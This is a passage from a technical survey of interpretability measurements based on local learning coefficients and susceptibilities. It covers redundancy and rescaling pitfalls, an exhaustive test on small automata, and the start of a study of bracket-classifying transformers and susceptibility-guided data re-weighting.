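The bound depends on which kinds of error a researcher allows. If an error can strike the last change of state, no later step can correct it, and C drops to zero. Murfet and Troiani therefore state the bound only for a chosen set of errors, with all other entries of the machine's table held at their correct values. For one machine that looks for an A, they list 30 possible errors and find 24 that never spoil the output on their own, given six short strings and two steps of running time. With only those 24 allowed, the LLC is at most 24/4 = 6 instead of 12, but they don't claim this for the full set of 30.

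Fault tolerance bounds the LLC, but a low LLC does not imply fault tolerance. Suppose a machine has two kinds of error, one that has no effect and one that immediately ruins the output. Here d = 2, the loss is w², and the LLC is 1/2, which is also the bound for a machine that corrects any single error. An error that has no effect can therefore lower the LLC by as much as the ability to correct errors does.

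### Changes that leave the loss alone

The appendix with the absorbing automaton also contains a clear example of a difference that goes undetected. Snikkers and colleagues let the machine write on its tape, with a probability of writing the wrong symbol for each combination of symbol and state. This adds four weights. The head moves right at every step and never rereads what it has written, so the four weights don't affect the machine's final state, and the loss is still q_T·w^(2T).

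These weights describe a four-dimensional family of distinct machines that all compute the same function. Sixteen of these machines write deterministically, with each probability equal to 0 or 1. One of them leaves the tape unchanged, and another turns every A into a blank. When w has its correct value of 0, the loss is zero for any writing weights. The component observable is then zero everywhere, and so is the susceptibility for every input. The LLC stays at 1/(2T), because adding the writing weights only multiplies the low-loss volume by a constant.

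More data or better sampling would not make the measurement detect what the program writes on the tape. A measurement that did detect it would also respond to every other part of a program that has no effect on the output. Missing the writing is harmful only if someone cares what is left on the tape.

The measurements can also miss weights that matter when parts are redundant. Suppose two parts of a machine do the same job and fail independently with probabilities u and v, and the output is wrong only if both fail. The error probability is uv and the loss is u²v². Both weights are 0 at the correct solution. If we freeze v at 0 and vary u, the loss is zero for every u, so u has a weight-refined LLC of 0 and zero susceptibility, exactly like a weight that does nothing. Single ablations have the same weakness, as the introduction described, and the new measurements share it when the redundancy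 is exact and the researcher varies one part at a time. Treating both weights as one component reveals that they matter in this example, since their joint LLC is 1/2, but the researcher must first suspect that the two weights belong together.

The absorbing automaton avoids this because the same weight controls all three attempts to leave the reject state. Attention heads are an intermediate case. They add their outputs to a shared vector, so disturbing one of two similar heads would usually raise the loss somewhat, even if the other would be enough on its own.

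### When two solutions must respond alike

A single argument covers the writing weights and many other cases. Suppose a map g takes the neighbourhood of one solution onto the neighbourhood of another, with four properties:

- it preserves volume, both overall and within each component;
- the loss on every example is the same at g(w) as at w;
- the prior, including any penalty for distance, has the same density at g(w) as at w;
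- settings that vary only a given component go to settings that vary only the matching component.

The posterior around the second solution is then a relabelled copy of the posterior around the first, so any average over the second neighbourhood equals the average of the corresponding function over the first. The loss on each example carries over unchanged, as does the component observable, which is built from the loss. The covariances between them are therefore equal, and the two solutions have the same susceptibility for every input and every matching component. They also have the same refined LLCs.

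Snikkers and colleagues prove that symmetries of a machine reappear in its response matrix, using a version of this argument that also allows the inputs to be permuted. A simple example is swapping the names of two intermediate states throughout a machine's instructions. In a neural network, one can swap two hidden units along with all their connections. Equal responses are desirable in these cases because the swap changes nothing of substance.

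For the writing weights, the map that replaces each probability b with 1−b has all four properties under a uniform prior. It turns the machine that preserves its tape into the machine that writes the opposite symbol each time. Similarly, in a neural network with tanh units, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A unit that was positive when some feature was present becomes negative instead. If a researcher's criterion for the mechanism includes that sign, no susceptibility with a loss-based observable can recover the sign.

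The argument holds only if the losses agree throughout the two neighbourhoods, not just at the two solutions. The machines with and without recovery agree at w = 0, but they respond differently because their losses differ as soon as w is positive. Networks that learn Nested or Equal-Count from the same brackets classify all the training strings correctly. They could likewise respond differently to those strings, but the mathematics does not guarantee that they will.

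Equal responses also don't imply that such a map exists. A response matrix is a finite list of averages, and two different landscapes can have the same averages. This can happen more easily when the matrix covers fewer components and inputs. Murfet and Troiani's two machines for finding an A have the same geometry when only one entry can contain errors, but a comparison that allowed errors in other entries could still separate them.

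### Rescaled layers

False alarms can arise even when the function and the exact LLC are both unchanged. The doubling and halving of weights described in the introduction changes neither. It works for ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. To apply it to a whole layer, one multiplies the incoming weights and biases by a positive number c and divides the outgoing weights by c. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the full family of these changes, in which each hidden unit can have its own factor.

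The rescaling is a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, so by the theorem of Lau and colleagues the exact LLC stays the same. The estimator's penalty for distance, however, amounts to a round Gaussian prior, which treats a step of a given length equally in every direction. After the rescaling, a proportional change in the enlarged weights is a longer step than before, and a proportional change in the shrunken weights is a shorter one. In terms of the original weights, the penalty is now γc² for the layer that grew and γ/c² for the layer that shrank. Of the four conditions above, the one on the prior fails. (The rescaling can also multiply volumes by a constant, but that cancels from the averages.)

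A network with two weights shows how large the effect can be. The network outputs v·ReLU(u·x) and is trained with squared-error loss to output 1 on the single input x = 1. For u > 0, the loss is (uv−1)², which is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1. With either weight frozen, the loss is quadratic in the other, so the exact weight-refined LLC is 1/2 for both weights at both settings. The formula from the previous section gives the estimates for nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

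| Setting | Exact LLC of u | Estimate for u | Exact LLC of v | Estimate for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| u = 10, v = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The two weights play equal parts in the same product at both settings, but someone who saw only the estimates for the second setting would conclude that v carries nearly all the information and u nearly none. The order of the estimates is no more reliable than their values here, since the two weights tied at the first setting and differ by a factor of more than 300 at the second.

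Attention heads can be rescaled in a similar way. Where a head attends depends on the products of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Scaling up the weights that produce the queries and scaling down those that produce the keys by the same factor leaves every product unchanged. Both sets of weights usually belong to the same component, so the head's estimate can change even though its behavior does not. Susceptibilities estimated with the same penalty can change too. Standardization removes a factor common to a whole column, but a new penalty affects steep and shallow directions differently, so it can also change the pattern within the column.

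How much this matters in practice depends on the sampler and its settings. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports a test on ReLU networks in which the rescaling factor ranged over eight orders of magnitude. The estimated LLC stayed constant up to sampling error, provided the sampler used suitable preconditioning. Preconditioning adapts the step size to each weight, whereas the SGLD step described earlier uses one step size for all weights.

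Preconditioning alone can't fix this, because every accurate sampler for a given posterior gives the same averages. If the penalty is strong and stays round, as in the table, the estimates will change when the weights are rescaled, however well the sampler works. The penalty must either be weak enough not to matter or change scale along with the weights. A quick check is to rescale a trained network by several values of c and see whether its estimates change.

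### The choice of what may vary

All these results depend on which changes to the solution one allows. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) isolates this dependence with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. One mechanism is a lookup table with separate scores for every pair of inputs a and b. Another is a shared rule, in which the score of an answer y depends only on the remainder of y−a−b. Both can give exactly the same probabilities for every answer to every pair of inputs.

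Lžičař counts the independent ways small changes to a mechanism can alter its predictions. For p = 5 there are 25 input pairs. Each pair has five scores, but adding the same constant to all five leaves the predictions unchanged, so there are four independent changes per pair. The lookup table therefore allows 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes, while the shared rule allows only 4, because altering the rule alters all 25 answers together. In these two families the loss is quadratic in every direction that changes the predictions, and the LLC is half the number of independent changes, or 50 for the lookup table and 2 for the shared rule. For general p, the lookup table allows p²(p−1) independent changes and the shared rule allows p−1.

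The two mechanisms make identical predictions but have very different counts. The difference comes from the family of allowed changes, not the number of parameters. Lžičař proves that adding unused weights, or replacing one weight with the sum of two, leaves the count the same. But if we write out the shared rule's scores as a table and let every entry vary, the count becomes 100, although the predictions are the same as before. Lžičař also shows that for any fixed set of predictions with no zero probabilities, we can choose a family with any number of independent changes, from none up to the lookup table's total.

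Lžičař confirmed this by training ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units to perfect accuracy on the full addition table. Their counts were 100, 294 and 1,210 for p = 5, 7 and 11, which are the values for a lookup table. Networks built to share one rule had counts of 4, 6 and 10, and so did the ordinary networks when Lžičař considered only the shared part of each change. Untrained networks with random weights had the same counts for p = 5 and 7. The count therefore reflects the architecture and the allowed changes, and does not show which algorithm an ordinary network learned.

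Another experiment used small transformers whose weights came from a compiler, so Lžičař knew which internal directions carried each step of the program. The experiment tested whether changes along a candidate pair of directions could account for the effect of ablating the compiler's pair, on strings held out from the fit. The compiler's own pair did so almost perfectly at four intermediate steps. Pairs belonging to other steps had relative errors of at least 0.67, while the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058. The test favoured the compiler's pair because the effect to be explained came from ablating that pair, but all 500 random pairs did equally well at the final output steps. The compiler's pair also lost its advantage at three of the four intermediate steps when Lžičař let the two directions in a pair mix freely instead of scaling each one separately.

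Refined LLCs and susceptibilities are best compared within a fixed family of models. Two networks with the same architecture, compared on the same component with the same prior, at least allow the same changes to their weights. If the architectures differ, a gap like that between 50 and 2 could come entirely from the changes each architecture allows.

It is not known whether a particular value of the LLC identifies a mechanism, even when the architecture is fixed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) poses this as an open problem for modular addition, which some networks solve by representing numbers as waves, with each neuron using a single frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, within a bounded region of weights containing such a solution, every exact solution with the lowest LLC has this form, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. A proof would make it possible to infer the mechanism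 from the LLC, at least in this setting.

The examples of both kinds of error are these:

| Error | Example | What really differs | What the measurements give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed difference | Machines that write different symbols behind the head | The tape they leave behind | Same LLC, zero response to every input |
| Missed difference | An exact backup and an idle weight, each varied alone | Only the backup can do the job | LLC of 0 and zero response for both |
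| False alarm | ReLU network rescaled by c = 10 | Only the scale of the weights | Same exact LLCs, but estimates of 0.12 and 0.12 become 0.0015 and 0.48 |
| False alarm | A shared addition rule for p = 5, with different changes allowed | Only the choice of what may vary | LLC of 2 or 50 |

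## An exhaustive test on small automata

Hand-picked machines show that both kinds of error can happen, but not how often. Snikkers and colleagues examined every automaton that solves one small task, up to a convention about unused instructions. Each automaton's instructions form a finite table, so the researchers could work out its mechanism from its runs and then check whether the response matrix contains the same information.

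### The task and the noisy machines

As in the introduction, the task is to accept a string of letters (A and B) or digits (0 and 1) if it contains an A or a 0, and to reject it otherwise. Each machine has five states: a start state, two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂, and the final states "accept" and "reject". At each step it reads one symbol, looks up its next state in a table and moves one place to the right. After the end of the string it reads blanks. Every run lasts five steps, and a machine that reaches accept or reject stays there.

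The table has 15 entries to fill in, one for each of the five symbols (including the blank) in each of three states (the start state, s₁ and s₂). Each entry can be any of the five states, so there are 5¹⁵, or about 30.5 billion, possible tables. The inputs are the 28 non-empty strings of up to three symbols. A correct machine rejects six of them (B, BB, BBB, 1, 11 and 111) and accepts the other 22. Of the possible tables, 18,980,499 classify all 28 strings correctly.

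Many of these tables differ only in entries that no run on the 28 inputs uses. The previous section's convention for unused instructions keeps one machine from each such group, leaving 38,019 machines.

To get a smooth loss, they replace each entry with a probability distribution over the five states. Each entry is a component with four free numbers, so the whole machine has 60. For a given input, one can compute the probability of each state step by step. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the machine ends in the right state. Because there are only 28 inputs, the sampler can compute this loss exactly instead of estimating it from random batches.

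The response matrix has 28 rows and 15 columns. Snikkers and colleagues estimate it with the two kinds of chain that Baker and colleagues introduced, then standardize the columns. Their inverse temperature β, which corresponds to the earlier nβ, is 30. They replace the distance penalty with a prior that puts most of its mass near the original table. Under this prior alone, each entry has its correct value with an average probability of 0.96.

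### Two ways to use the intermediate states

The tables below define M₁ and M₄, the two machines from the introduction. In both, A works like 0 and B works like 1.

| Current state | M₁ reads A or 0 | M₁ reads B or 1 | M₁ reads blank | M₄ reads A or 0 | M₄ reads B or 1 | M₄ reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | s₁ | start | s₂ | accept | s₁ | unused |
| s₁ | s₁ | s₁ | accept | accept | s₂ | reject |
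| s₂ | unused | unused | reject | accept | s₁ | reject |

M₁ stays in the start state until it reads an A or reaches a blank. If it reads an A, it moves to s₁, stays there until the string ends, and then accepts. If it reaches a blank first, it goes through s₂ to reject. M₁ therefore visits s₁ only on strings it accepts and s₂ only on strings it rejects.

M₄ accepts as soon as it reads an A, but each B switches it between s₁ and s₂. The accepted string BBA and the rejected string BB both go through s₁ and then s₂, so neither state is specific to accepted or rejected strings.

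Snikkers and colleagues call a machine path-separable if one can divide all its states except the start state into an accept side and a reject side, so that the machine never visits the reject side on accepted inputs or the accept side on rejected inputs. The final states have fixed sides, but s₁ and s₂ can each go on either side, which gives four divisions. The path separation violation of a division is the share of intermediate steps that the machine spends on the wrong side, with shorter strings weighted more heavily. A machine's score is its lowest violation over the four divisions, which is 0 for M₁ and 1/16 for M₄.

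For this task, a machine is path-separable exactly when it stays in the start state on both B and 1. If it leaves the start state on B, it can't go straight to accept or reject, because B and BA need different answers, so it must go to s₁ or s₂. Both strings then visit that state, and no division works. The same argument applies to 1.

Now suppose the automaton stays in the start state on both symbols. A rejected string can then leave the start state only on a blank, so if it reached s₁, blanks alone would have to lead from s₁ to reject. If some accepted string also reached s₁, we could end that string there, and blanks alone would have to lead from s₁ to accept. Blanks can't lead from s₁ to both, so accepted and rejected strings share no state other than the start.

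Path separability is therefore a real but fairly elementary difference in mechanism, since two of the 15 entries determine whether a machine has it.

### Why separate paths give low-rank blocks

The main theorem concerns the rank of parts of the response matrix, where rank is the largest number of columns such that none is a linear combination of the others. For a path-separable machine, one such part is the block whose rows are the accepted inputs and whose columns are the entries for states on the reject side.

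In M₁, the entry for a blank in s₂ belongs to this block. On an accepted input, the machine never visits s₂ as long as every other entry keeps its correct value, so it accepts the input with certainty whatever value this entry takes. The loss on that input stays at zero throughout the component's chain.

The earlier formula for the estimate, with L for the average loss (which is zero at a correct machine) and ℓ_x for the loss on input x, was

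χ̂_x = −avg_C[ L·(ℓ_x − L) ] + avg_C[ L ] · avg_full[ ℓ_x − L ].

Setting ℓ_x = 0 in the component's chain turns the first term into avg_C[L²], which depends on the column but not on x. In the second term, avg_C[L] also depends only on the column, and avg_full[ℓ_x − L] depends only on x. If we call these three quantities c_C, a_C and b_x, each value in the block is

χ̂_x = c_C + a_C·b_x.

Every column is then a linear combination of the same two columns, one filled with ones and the other with the values b_x, so the block has rank at most 2. Standardization subtracts a constant from each column and rescales it, so the bound still holds. The same argument covers the other off-diagonal block, whose rows are rejected inputs and whose columns are entries for states on the accept side.

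The values b_x differ between inputs because the unrestricted chain disturbs all the entries at once. Accepted inputs can then enter s₂, some more often than others.

The formula holds for any set of draws, however few or unrepresentative. Finding a rank of at most 2 in the estimated blocks of a path-separable machine therefore confirms that the software works, but is not evidence that the sampler is accurate. The proof also requires the loss to stay exactly constant. In a transformer, changing an attention head's weights usually changes the loss on almost every token at least slightly, so the bound would hold only approximately, if at all.

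Curvature also reflects whether entries are used on separate paths. For each input, one can count the ways a single error in a given entry makes the answer wrong. Murfet and Troiani show that the mixed second derivative of the squared-error loss for two entries is proportional to the product of their counts, averaged over inputs. In M₁, no input uses both an entry for s₁ and an entry for s₂, so one of the two counts is always zero and so is the derivative.

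### The result for all 38,019 machines

The table below gives the measured ranks for M₁ and M₄ under each division. In each pair, the first rank is for accepted inputs and reject-side entries, and the second is for rejected inputs and accept-side entries. A block with no columns counts as rank 0.

| Intermediate states on the accept side | M₁ violation | M₁ ranks | M₄ violation | M₄ ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
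| s₁ only | 0 | 1, 2 | 3/32 | 4, 5 |
| s₂ only | 19/48 | 5, 1 | 1/12 | 5, 5 |
| both | 7/96 | 0, 3 | 11/96 | 0, 6 |
| neither | 31/96 | 6, 0 | 1/16 | 6, 0 |

M₁ has one division for which both ranks are at most 2, and M₄ has none. Snikkers and colleagues found that each of the 38,019 machines is path-separable exactly when both ranks are at most 2 for at least one division. They determined path separability from the noise-free runs and the ranks from the sampled responses, so neither calculation used the other's data.

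The theorem guarantees that path-separable machines pass the rank test. It does not guarantee that the remaining machines fail it, but all of those in this set do.

Small random errors do not explain the high ranks in this second half. Snikkers and colleagues checked this because almost any disturbance raises a matrix to full rank, and they had counted every singular value above rounding error toward the rank. Singular values measure the sizes of a matrix's independent parts, in descending order. In blocks that exceed the bound, the median third singular value is 0.52 times the largest, and in 99% of them the third is more than a tenth of the largest. In the blocks that the theorem covers, it is never more than 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the largest.

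Checking only one block can give the wrong answer. With s₁ on the accept side and s₂ on the reject side, the block for accepted inputs exceeds rank 2 in 99.8% of the machines that violate this division, but the block for rejected inputs usually has rank 2 whether or not a machine violates the division. With both intermediate states on the accept side, all but two of the 8,666 machines that violate the division exceed the bound. Since the overall rule has no exceptions, these two must be path-separable under another division.

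The converse doesn't hold in general, because it fails on a smaller set of inputs. If we leave out BB, BBB, 11 and 111, the only rejected inputs left are B and 1. M₄ is still not path-separable, because B and BA both visit s₁. But with both intermediate states on the accept side, the only non-empty block has two rows, so its rank is at most 2 for every machine. The rank test can distinguish the two types of machine only if there are enough inputs of each kind.

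Snikkers and colleagues also wrote each machine's response matrix as a list of 420 numbers and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the machines vary most. A machine's position along this direction correlates at −0.97 with its path separation violation and at 0.84 with its expected halting time, the average number of steps it takes to reach a final state.

These two correlations can both hold only if violation and halting time are themselves correlated at about −0.68 or more strongly. A plausible reason for this link is that a path-separable machine doesn't need s₁ or s₂ to solve the task, so it can pass through them just before giving its answer, which delays the answer. We therefore can't tell from the first component whether the responses depend more on the route a machine takes or on how long it takes.

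A linear classifier separates path-separable machines from the rest more directly. It made no errors in five-fold cross-validation on the standardized matrices, while a control with shuffled labels did no better than chance. The block pairing rejected inputs with entries for s₁ and s₂ makes up 14% of the matrix but received 37% of the classifier's squared weight. For most machines, the theorem restricts the rank of this block.

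The experiment establishes that the susceptibilities contain information about the paths, but in this setting a simpler test, ablating single table entries, would provide the same information. Redirecting one entry to the wrong final state changes the answer for an input if and only if that input's run uses the entry. Testing all 15 entries on all 28 inputs takes 420 trials per machine and identifies every state that each input visits.

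### Swapping symbols and states

A second theorem in the study concerns symmetry. Exchanging A with 0 and B with 1 throughout M₁'s table leaves the table unchanged. If the input distribution, the prior and the simulation of the noisy machine also treat the exchanged symbols alike, the theorem implies that the response that pairs input AB with the entry for A in s₁ equals the response that pairs input 01 with the entry for 0 in s₁, and likewise for every other matching pair of responses. This is the invariance argument from the previous section applied to a single machine.

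Some machines have tables that stay the same only if we also swap s₁ and s₂. One example is M₃, which uses s₁ for letters and s₂ for digits. It accepts immediately if the first symbol is A or 0, and otherwise goes to s₁ on an initial B or s₂ on an initial 1. It then stays in that state until it finds an A or a 0 and accepts, or reaches a blank and rejects. M₄ takes as long as M₃ on every string but uses both intermediate states for letters and digits alike.

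To measure how well an estimated matrix obeys a symmetry, Snikkers and colleagues split it into a part that stays the same under the exchange and a part that changes sign. The symmetry defect is the second part's share of the total squared size. It is 0 for a perfectly symmetric matrix and 0.5 on average for a matrix of independent random numbers. They compared the defect with an asymmetry score, which is the share of intermediate steps in the noise-free runs at which the exchanged input doesn't lead to the matching state.

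| Machine | Asymmetry, symbols exchanged | Defect | Asymmetry, symbols and s₁, s₂ exchanged | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0 | 0.040 | 19/48 | 0.297 |
| M₂ | 0 | 0.012 | 1/2 | 0.192 |
| M₃ | 17/96 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.016 |
| M₄ | 0 | 0.011 | 17/96 | 0.217 |
| M₅ | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

M₂ waits in the start state like M₁, but it sends accepted strings through both intermediate states and rejected strings through neither. M₅ never uses either intermediate state.

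The largest defect for a true symmetry is 0.040, and the smallest defect for a false one is 0.192. The measurement separates M₃ from M₄ but can't separate M₁ from M₄, which have the same symmetry. Among the five machines, a larger asymmetry doesn't always come with a larger defect. M₂ has the highest asymmetry in the table, but its defect is the lowest of the four nonzero cases.

Unlike the rank bound, which holds for every set of draws, the symmetry theorem holds only for exact averages, so these defects depend on the sampling. For a machine with the symmetry, an exact matrix would have a defect of 0, and M₁'s defect of 0.040 is random error from finite chains. A sampler biased in the same way for A and 0 would still give a defect near 0, so a low defect doesn't rule out bias.

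For most of the analysis of the full set, Snikkers and colleagues used a different simulation of the noisy machines, from Murfet and Troiani. Its results depend on the order of the entries in the table, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The symmetry still held approximately. In a plot of the machines along the second and third principal components, exchanging the symbols reflects a machine across one axis, and exchanging both the symbols and the intermediate states reflects it across the other. The median distance between a machine's reflected position and the actual position of its exchanged version was 0.06 or 0.07, depending on the exchange, compared with 1.42 for random pairs of machines.

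Repeating the measurements with a simulation that does satisfy the conditions gave a median defect of about 0.015 for machines with a symmetry and between 0.18 and 0.19 for machines without it. The rank rule again had no exceptions. The results therefore hold for more than one way of introducing errors, although two simulations are a small sample.

### Differences removed before the measurement

The 38,019 machines represent very different numbers of solutions. M₁ has four unused entries, each with five possible values, so it represents 625 tables. M₅ never visits s₁ or s₂, which leaves ten entries unused, so it represents 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tables, more than half of all the tables that solve the task.

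The tables in such a group have identical runs but can have different responses, like the absorbing automaton with and without recovery.

If we define a mechanism by the states a machine visits, merging the tables therefore removed most of the cases in which a false alarm could occur. The proof of the rank bound doesn't depend on the unused entries, so it covers all 18,980,499 solutions. The converse could still fail for some of the solutions that were left out. Measuring the 38,019 machines took about 3.3 hours on one graphics card, which implies roughly 1,650 hours for the full set at a single temperature. Snikkers and colleagues considered it impractical to compute and interpret measurements for that many machines.

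Some of the machines also disagree on longer strings. If we change M₄ so that a B in s₂ leads to reject, it still classifies all 28 strings correctly, because only BBB reaches this entry. But it rejects BBBA, which contains an A, so we can distinguish it from M₄ with one longer input, without measuring any responses.

The sampler may also be inaccurate. Snikkers and colleagues compare response matrices with a similarity score between 0 and 1, which is high when the same inputs respond alike in both. M₁ and M₂ score about 0.9, as do M₃ and M₄, while comparisons across the two pairs score 0.4 to 0.6. When they ran a second sampler on one automaton with a more spread-out prior, the two samplers' results scored at least 0.988. With the concentrated prior from the main experiments, the score was only 0.49, about as low as between a path-separable machine and one that is not path-separable.

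This doesn't show that the main sampler was wrong, because the concentrated prior has infinite density at the boundary of the allowed probabilities, which greatly slows the second sampler. Snikkers and colleagues regard the comparison as informative only for the more spread-out prior, so the exact sizes of the responses have no independent check at the settings used for the main results. The rank bound doesn't require this check, and the classifier only requires that the errors leave the two types of machine distinguishable.

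### Clusters that appear only at some temperatures

At β = 0, the draws come from the prior alone. As β increases, they concentrate on changes that cause few errors. Snikkers and colleagues measured all 38,019 machines at 35 values of β from 0 to 1,000 and plotted them on a series of two-dimensional maps, placing machines with similar responses close together.

Some groups were present at nearly every temperature. One such grouping sorts machines by how long they take to accept the strings A and 0. On average, 89% of a machine's 20 nearest neighbours had the same pair of halting times at β = 1, and 90% did at β = 610. The largest group contains 44% of the machines, so random neighbours would match far less often.

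Other groups appeared only as β increased. At low values, the path-separable machines were mixed with machines that have a small but nonzero violation. The two kinds gradually separated as β rose to about 17. At higher values, two groups of machines with a small violation also split off from the remaining machines. One group stays in the start state on B but not on 1, and the other stays there on 1 but not on B.

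By β = 30, the path-separable machines in which both s₁ and s₂ lead to accept on a blank had formed a compact disc, apart from the other path-separable machines. The others had a finer structure that was visible at β = 1,000 but not at β = 1 or β = 30.

| Group of machines | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Same halting times on A and 0 | Across the range, with little change |
| Path-separable, apart from those with small violations | Gradually, as β rises to about 17 |
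| Staying in the start state on only one of B and 1 | As a distinct group above about 17 |
| Path-separable, with both s₁ and s₂ accepting on a blank | Between β = 1 and β = 30 |
| Subgroups of the other path-separable machines | At β = 1,000, but not at 1 or 30 |

After seeing the maps, Snikkers and colleagues used trial and error to find the table entries that define the later groups. Such maps can also create groups that are not in the data. The linear classifier confirms the division between path-separable and other machines independently of the map, but the evidence for the finer groups is weaker.

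*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) gives some reason to expect a similar dependence outside automata. It compared the usual susceptibilities of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, with a version at nβ = 0, where the draws are Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The same clustering procedure found 510 groups of tokens in the usual data and 288 at nβ = 0, where opening and closing quotation marks did not form separate groups. So if two mechanisms fall into the same cluster at one temperature, it is worth repeating the measurement at others before concluding that they respond alike.

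## Bracket classifiers that fit the same data by different rules

Snikkers and colleagues could examine every automaton because each one is a short table. A transformer has far too many possible weight settings to examine them all, so researchers need another way to find out how each network works. In the bracket task from the introduction, a network's answers to strings withheld from training show whether it follows Nested or Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet used this task to test whether susceptibilities measured on the training strings could guide a change to the data that would make new networks learn one rule instead of the other.

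### The withheld strings

Li and colleagues generated strings of even length, up to 40 brackets long. Half of their 200,000 training strings are correctly nested, so both rules accept them, and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so both rules reject them. Strings with equal numbers of each bracket but wrong nesting appear only in a separate test set of 1,000. A network's accuracy on this set is the share it rejects, so Nested would score 1 and Equal-Count would score 0.

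They trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random seed and the weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training). All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training, but their answers to the withheld strings varied widely. Sixty-six networks accepted every withheld string, as Equal-Count does. Only three rejected all of them, and 28 rejected at least 90%, so "Nested" is an approximate label for most of the networks that carry it. Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted a withheld string whenever it began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have relied on that rule for the training strings, because it misclassifies half of the strings that should be rejected.

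Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could move a network's accuracy on the withheld strings by more than 0.9. Wang and Murfet's main comparisons use this variation in 30 of the networks, all with four heads per layer and the same weight decay. Fifteen have two layers and fifteen have three, and within each group only the random seeds differ.

### Why the posterior prefers a lower coefficient

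Suppose one region of weights implements Nested and another implements Equal-Count. To compare their posterior mass, take a solution with training loss L₀ and LLC λ. Near it, the volume of settings whose excess loss is close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies this by exp(−n(L₀ + ε)). Adding up over ε gives

mass ∝ exp(−nL₀) · ∫ ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nε) dε = exp(−nL₀) · Γ(λ) · n^(−λ),

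where Γ(λ) is a number that doesn't depend on n. Dividing the mass of one region by that of the other and taking logarithms gives

log odds of Nested over Equal-Count ≈ n(L_EQ − L_N) + (λ_EQ − λ_N)·log n,

up to terms that don't grow with n. If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes, which leaves the preference for a lower LLC described in the introduction. For 200,000 strings log n is about 12.2, so an LLC lower by 1 makes a region about 200,000 times as probable.

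The two losses must be almost exactly equal for the comparison to depend on the LLC, because the loss term grows with n and the LLC term only with log n. A difference in average loss of 0.0001 contributes 20 to the log odds, as much as an LLC difference of 1.6. Two networks with perfect accuracy can easily differ by that much, since the loss also depends on how confident their correct answers are. Wang and Murfet treat both rules as having zero training loss, so their comparison depends only on the LLC.

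Changing the data can alter this preference even if both solutions still fit. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found an example with images of handwritten digits. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits a subset containing 1% of them, but training on the subset alone never produced a network like it. They attribute this to such solutions occupying a small volume when data are scarce and a relatively larger one as data are added. Wang and Murfet changed the mixture of data rather than the amount.

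### From responses to new weights for the data

To favour Nested, one would lower the LLC at the Nested solution and raise it at the Equal-Count solution. Wang and Murfet measure the susceptibility of the whole network's excess loss at each solution, for each of m training strings. This gives a response matrix with two rows (here the solutions are the rows and the strings are the columns):

χ^N = (χ^N₁, …, χ^N_m) and χ^EQ = (χ^EQ₁, …, χ^EQ_m).

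Let h = (h₁, …, h_m) be the changes in the weights of the strings. To first order, and up to a constant factor, the two solutions respond by χ^N·h and χ^EQ·h. The aim is to find an h for which

χ^N·h = −η and χ^EQ·h = +η,

where η is a small positive number. These are two equations in m unknowns, so they usually have many solutions. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which must be a combination of the two rows, h = p·χ^N + q·χ^EQ. Any other part of h would make it larger without affecting either response.

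Write P for the sum of squares of the Nested row, Q for that of the Equal-Count row, and R for the sum of the products of their entries. Substituting the combination into the two equations gives pP + qR = −η and pR + qQ = η. Solving for p and q gives the re-weighting

h = η/(PQ − R²) · [ (P + R)·χ^EQ − (Q + R)·χ^N ].

If P = Q, this simplifies to

h = η/(P − R) · (χ^EQ − χ^N).

The difference in parentheses is the susceptibility gap. A string gains weight if it raises the excess loss more at Equal-Count than at Nested, and loses weight if the reverse is true. Wang and Murfet derive this case under the extra condition R = 0, which affects only the constant in front.

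Suppose three strings have χ^N = (2, −1, −1) and χ^EQ = (−1, 2, −1). Then P = Q = 6 and R = −3, so h = η·(−1/3, 1/3, 0). The first string loses weight, the second gains the same amount and the third is unchanged. If we double the Nested row, P and Q are no longer equal, and the full formula gives h = η·(−1/6, 1/3, −1/6). This removes weight from the third string, whereas following the gap, now (−5, 4, 1), would add weight to it.

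The gap is still a sensible choice in that case, because the posterior's preference depends only on the difference between the two LLCs. A re-weighting h changes the difference between the two responses by h·(χ^EQ − χ^N), and among re-weightings of a given size, the one proportional to the gap changes it the most. The full formula is needed only if the two responses must also be equal and opposite.

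Both approaches work poorly when the solutions respond almost alike. The gap is then small and PQ − R² is close to zero, so small errors in the measured responses become large errors in h. Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularization, which adds a small positive constant to P and Q before solving. This limits the errors but adds some bias. If the two rows are identical, as they are for the machines that write different symbols behind the head, no re-weighting can separate the solutions to first order.

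### Choosing the strings

Wang and Murfet measured the responses of all 30 networks to 1,024 random training strings. They sampled with nβ = 100, γ = 500 and four chains of 5,000 draws. Their step size was 0.000003, a hundredth of the 0.0003 they used in their language-model experiments, because larger steps often made the sampler unstable.

They then ranked the networks by accuracy on the withheld strings. They took the top three, which scored between 0.911 and 0.915, to represent Nested, and the bottom three, which scored 0.111, 0.001 and 0, to represent Equal-Count. They averaged the responses within each group and looked for the strings where the two averages differed most, in either direction.

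The height at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. Equal-Count requires the height to end at zero. Nested also requires it never to fall below zero.

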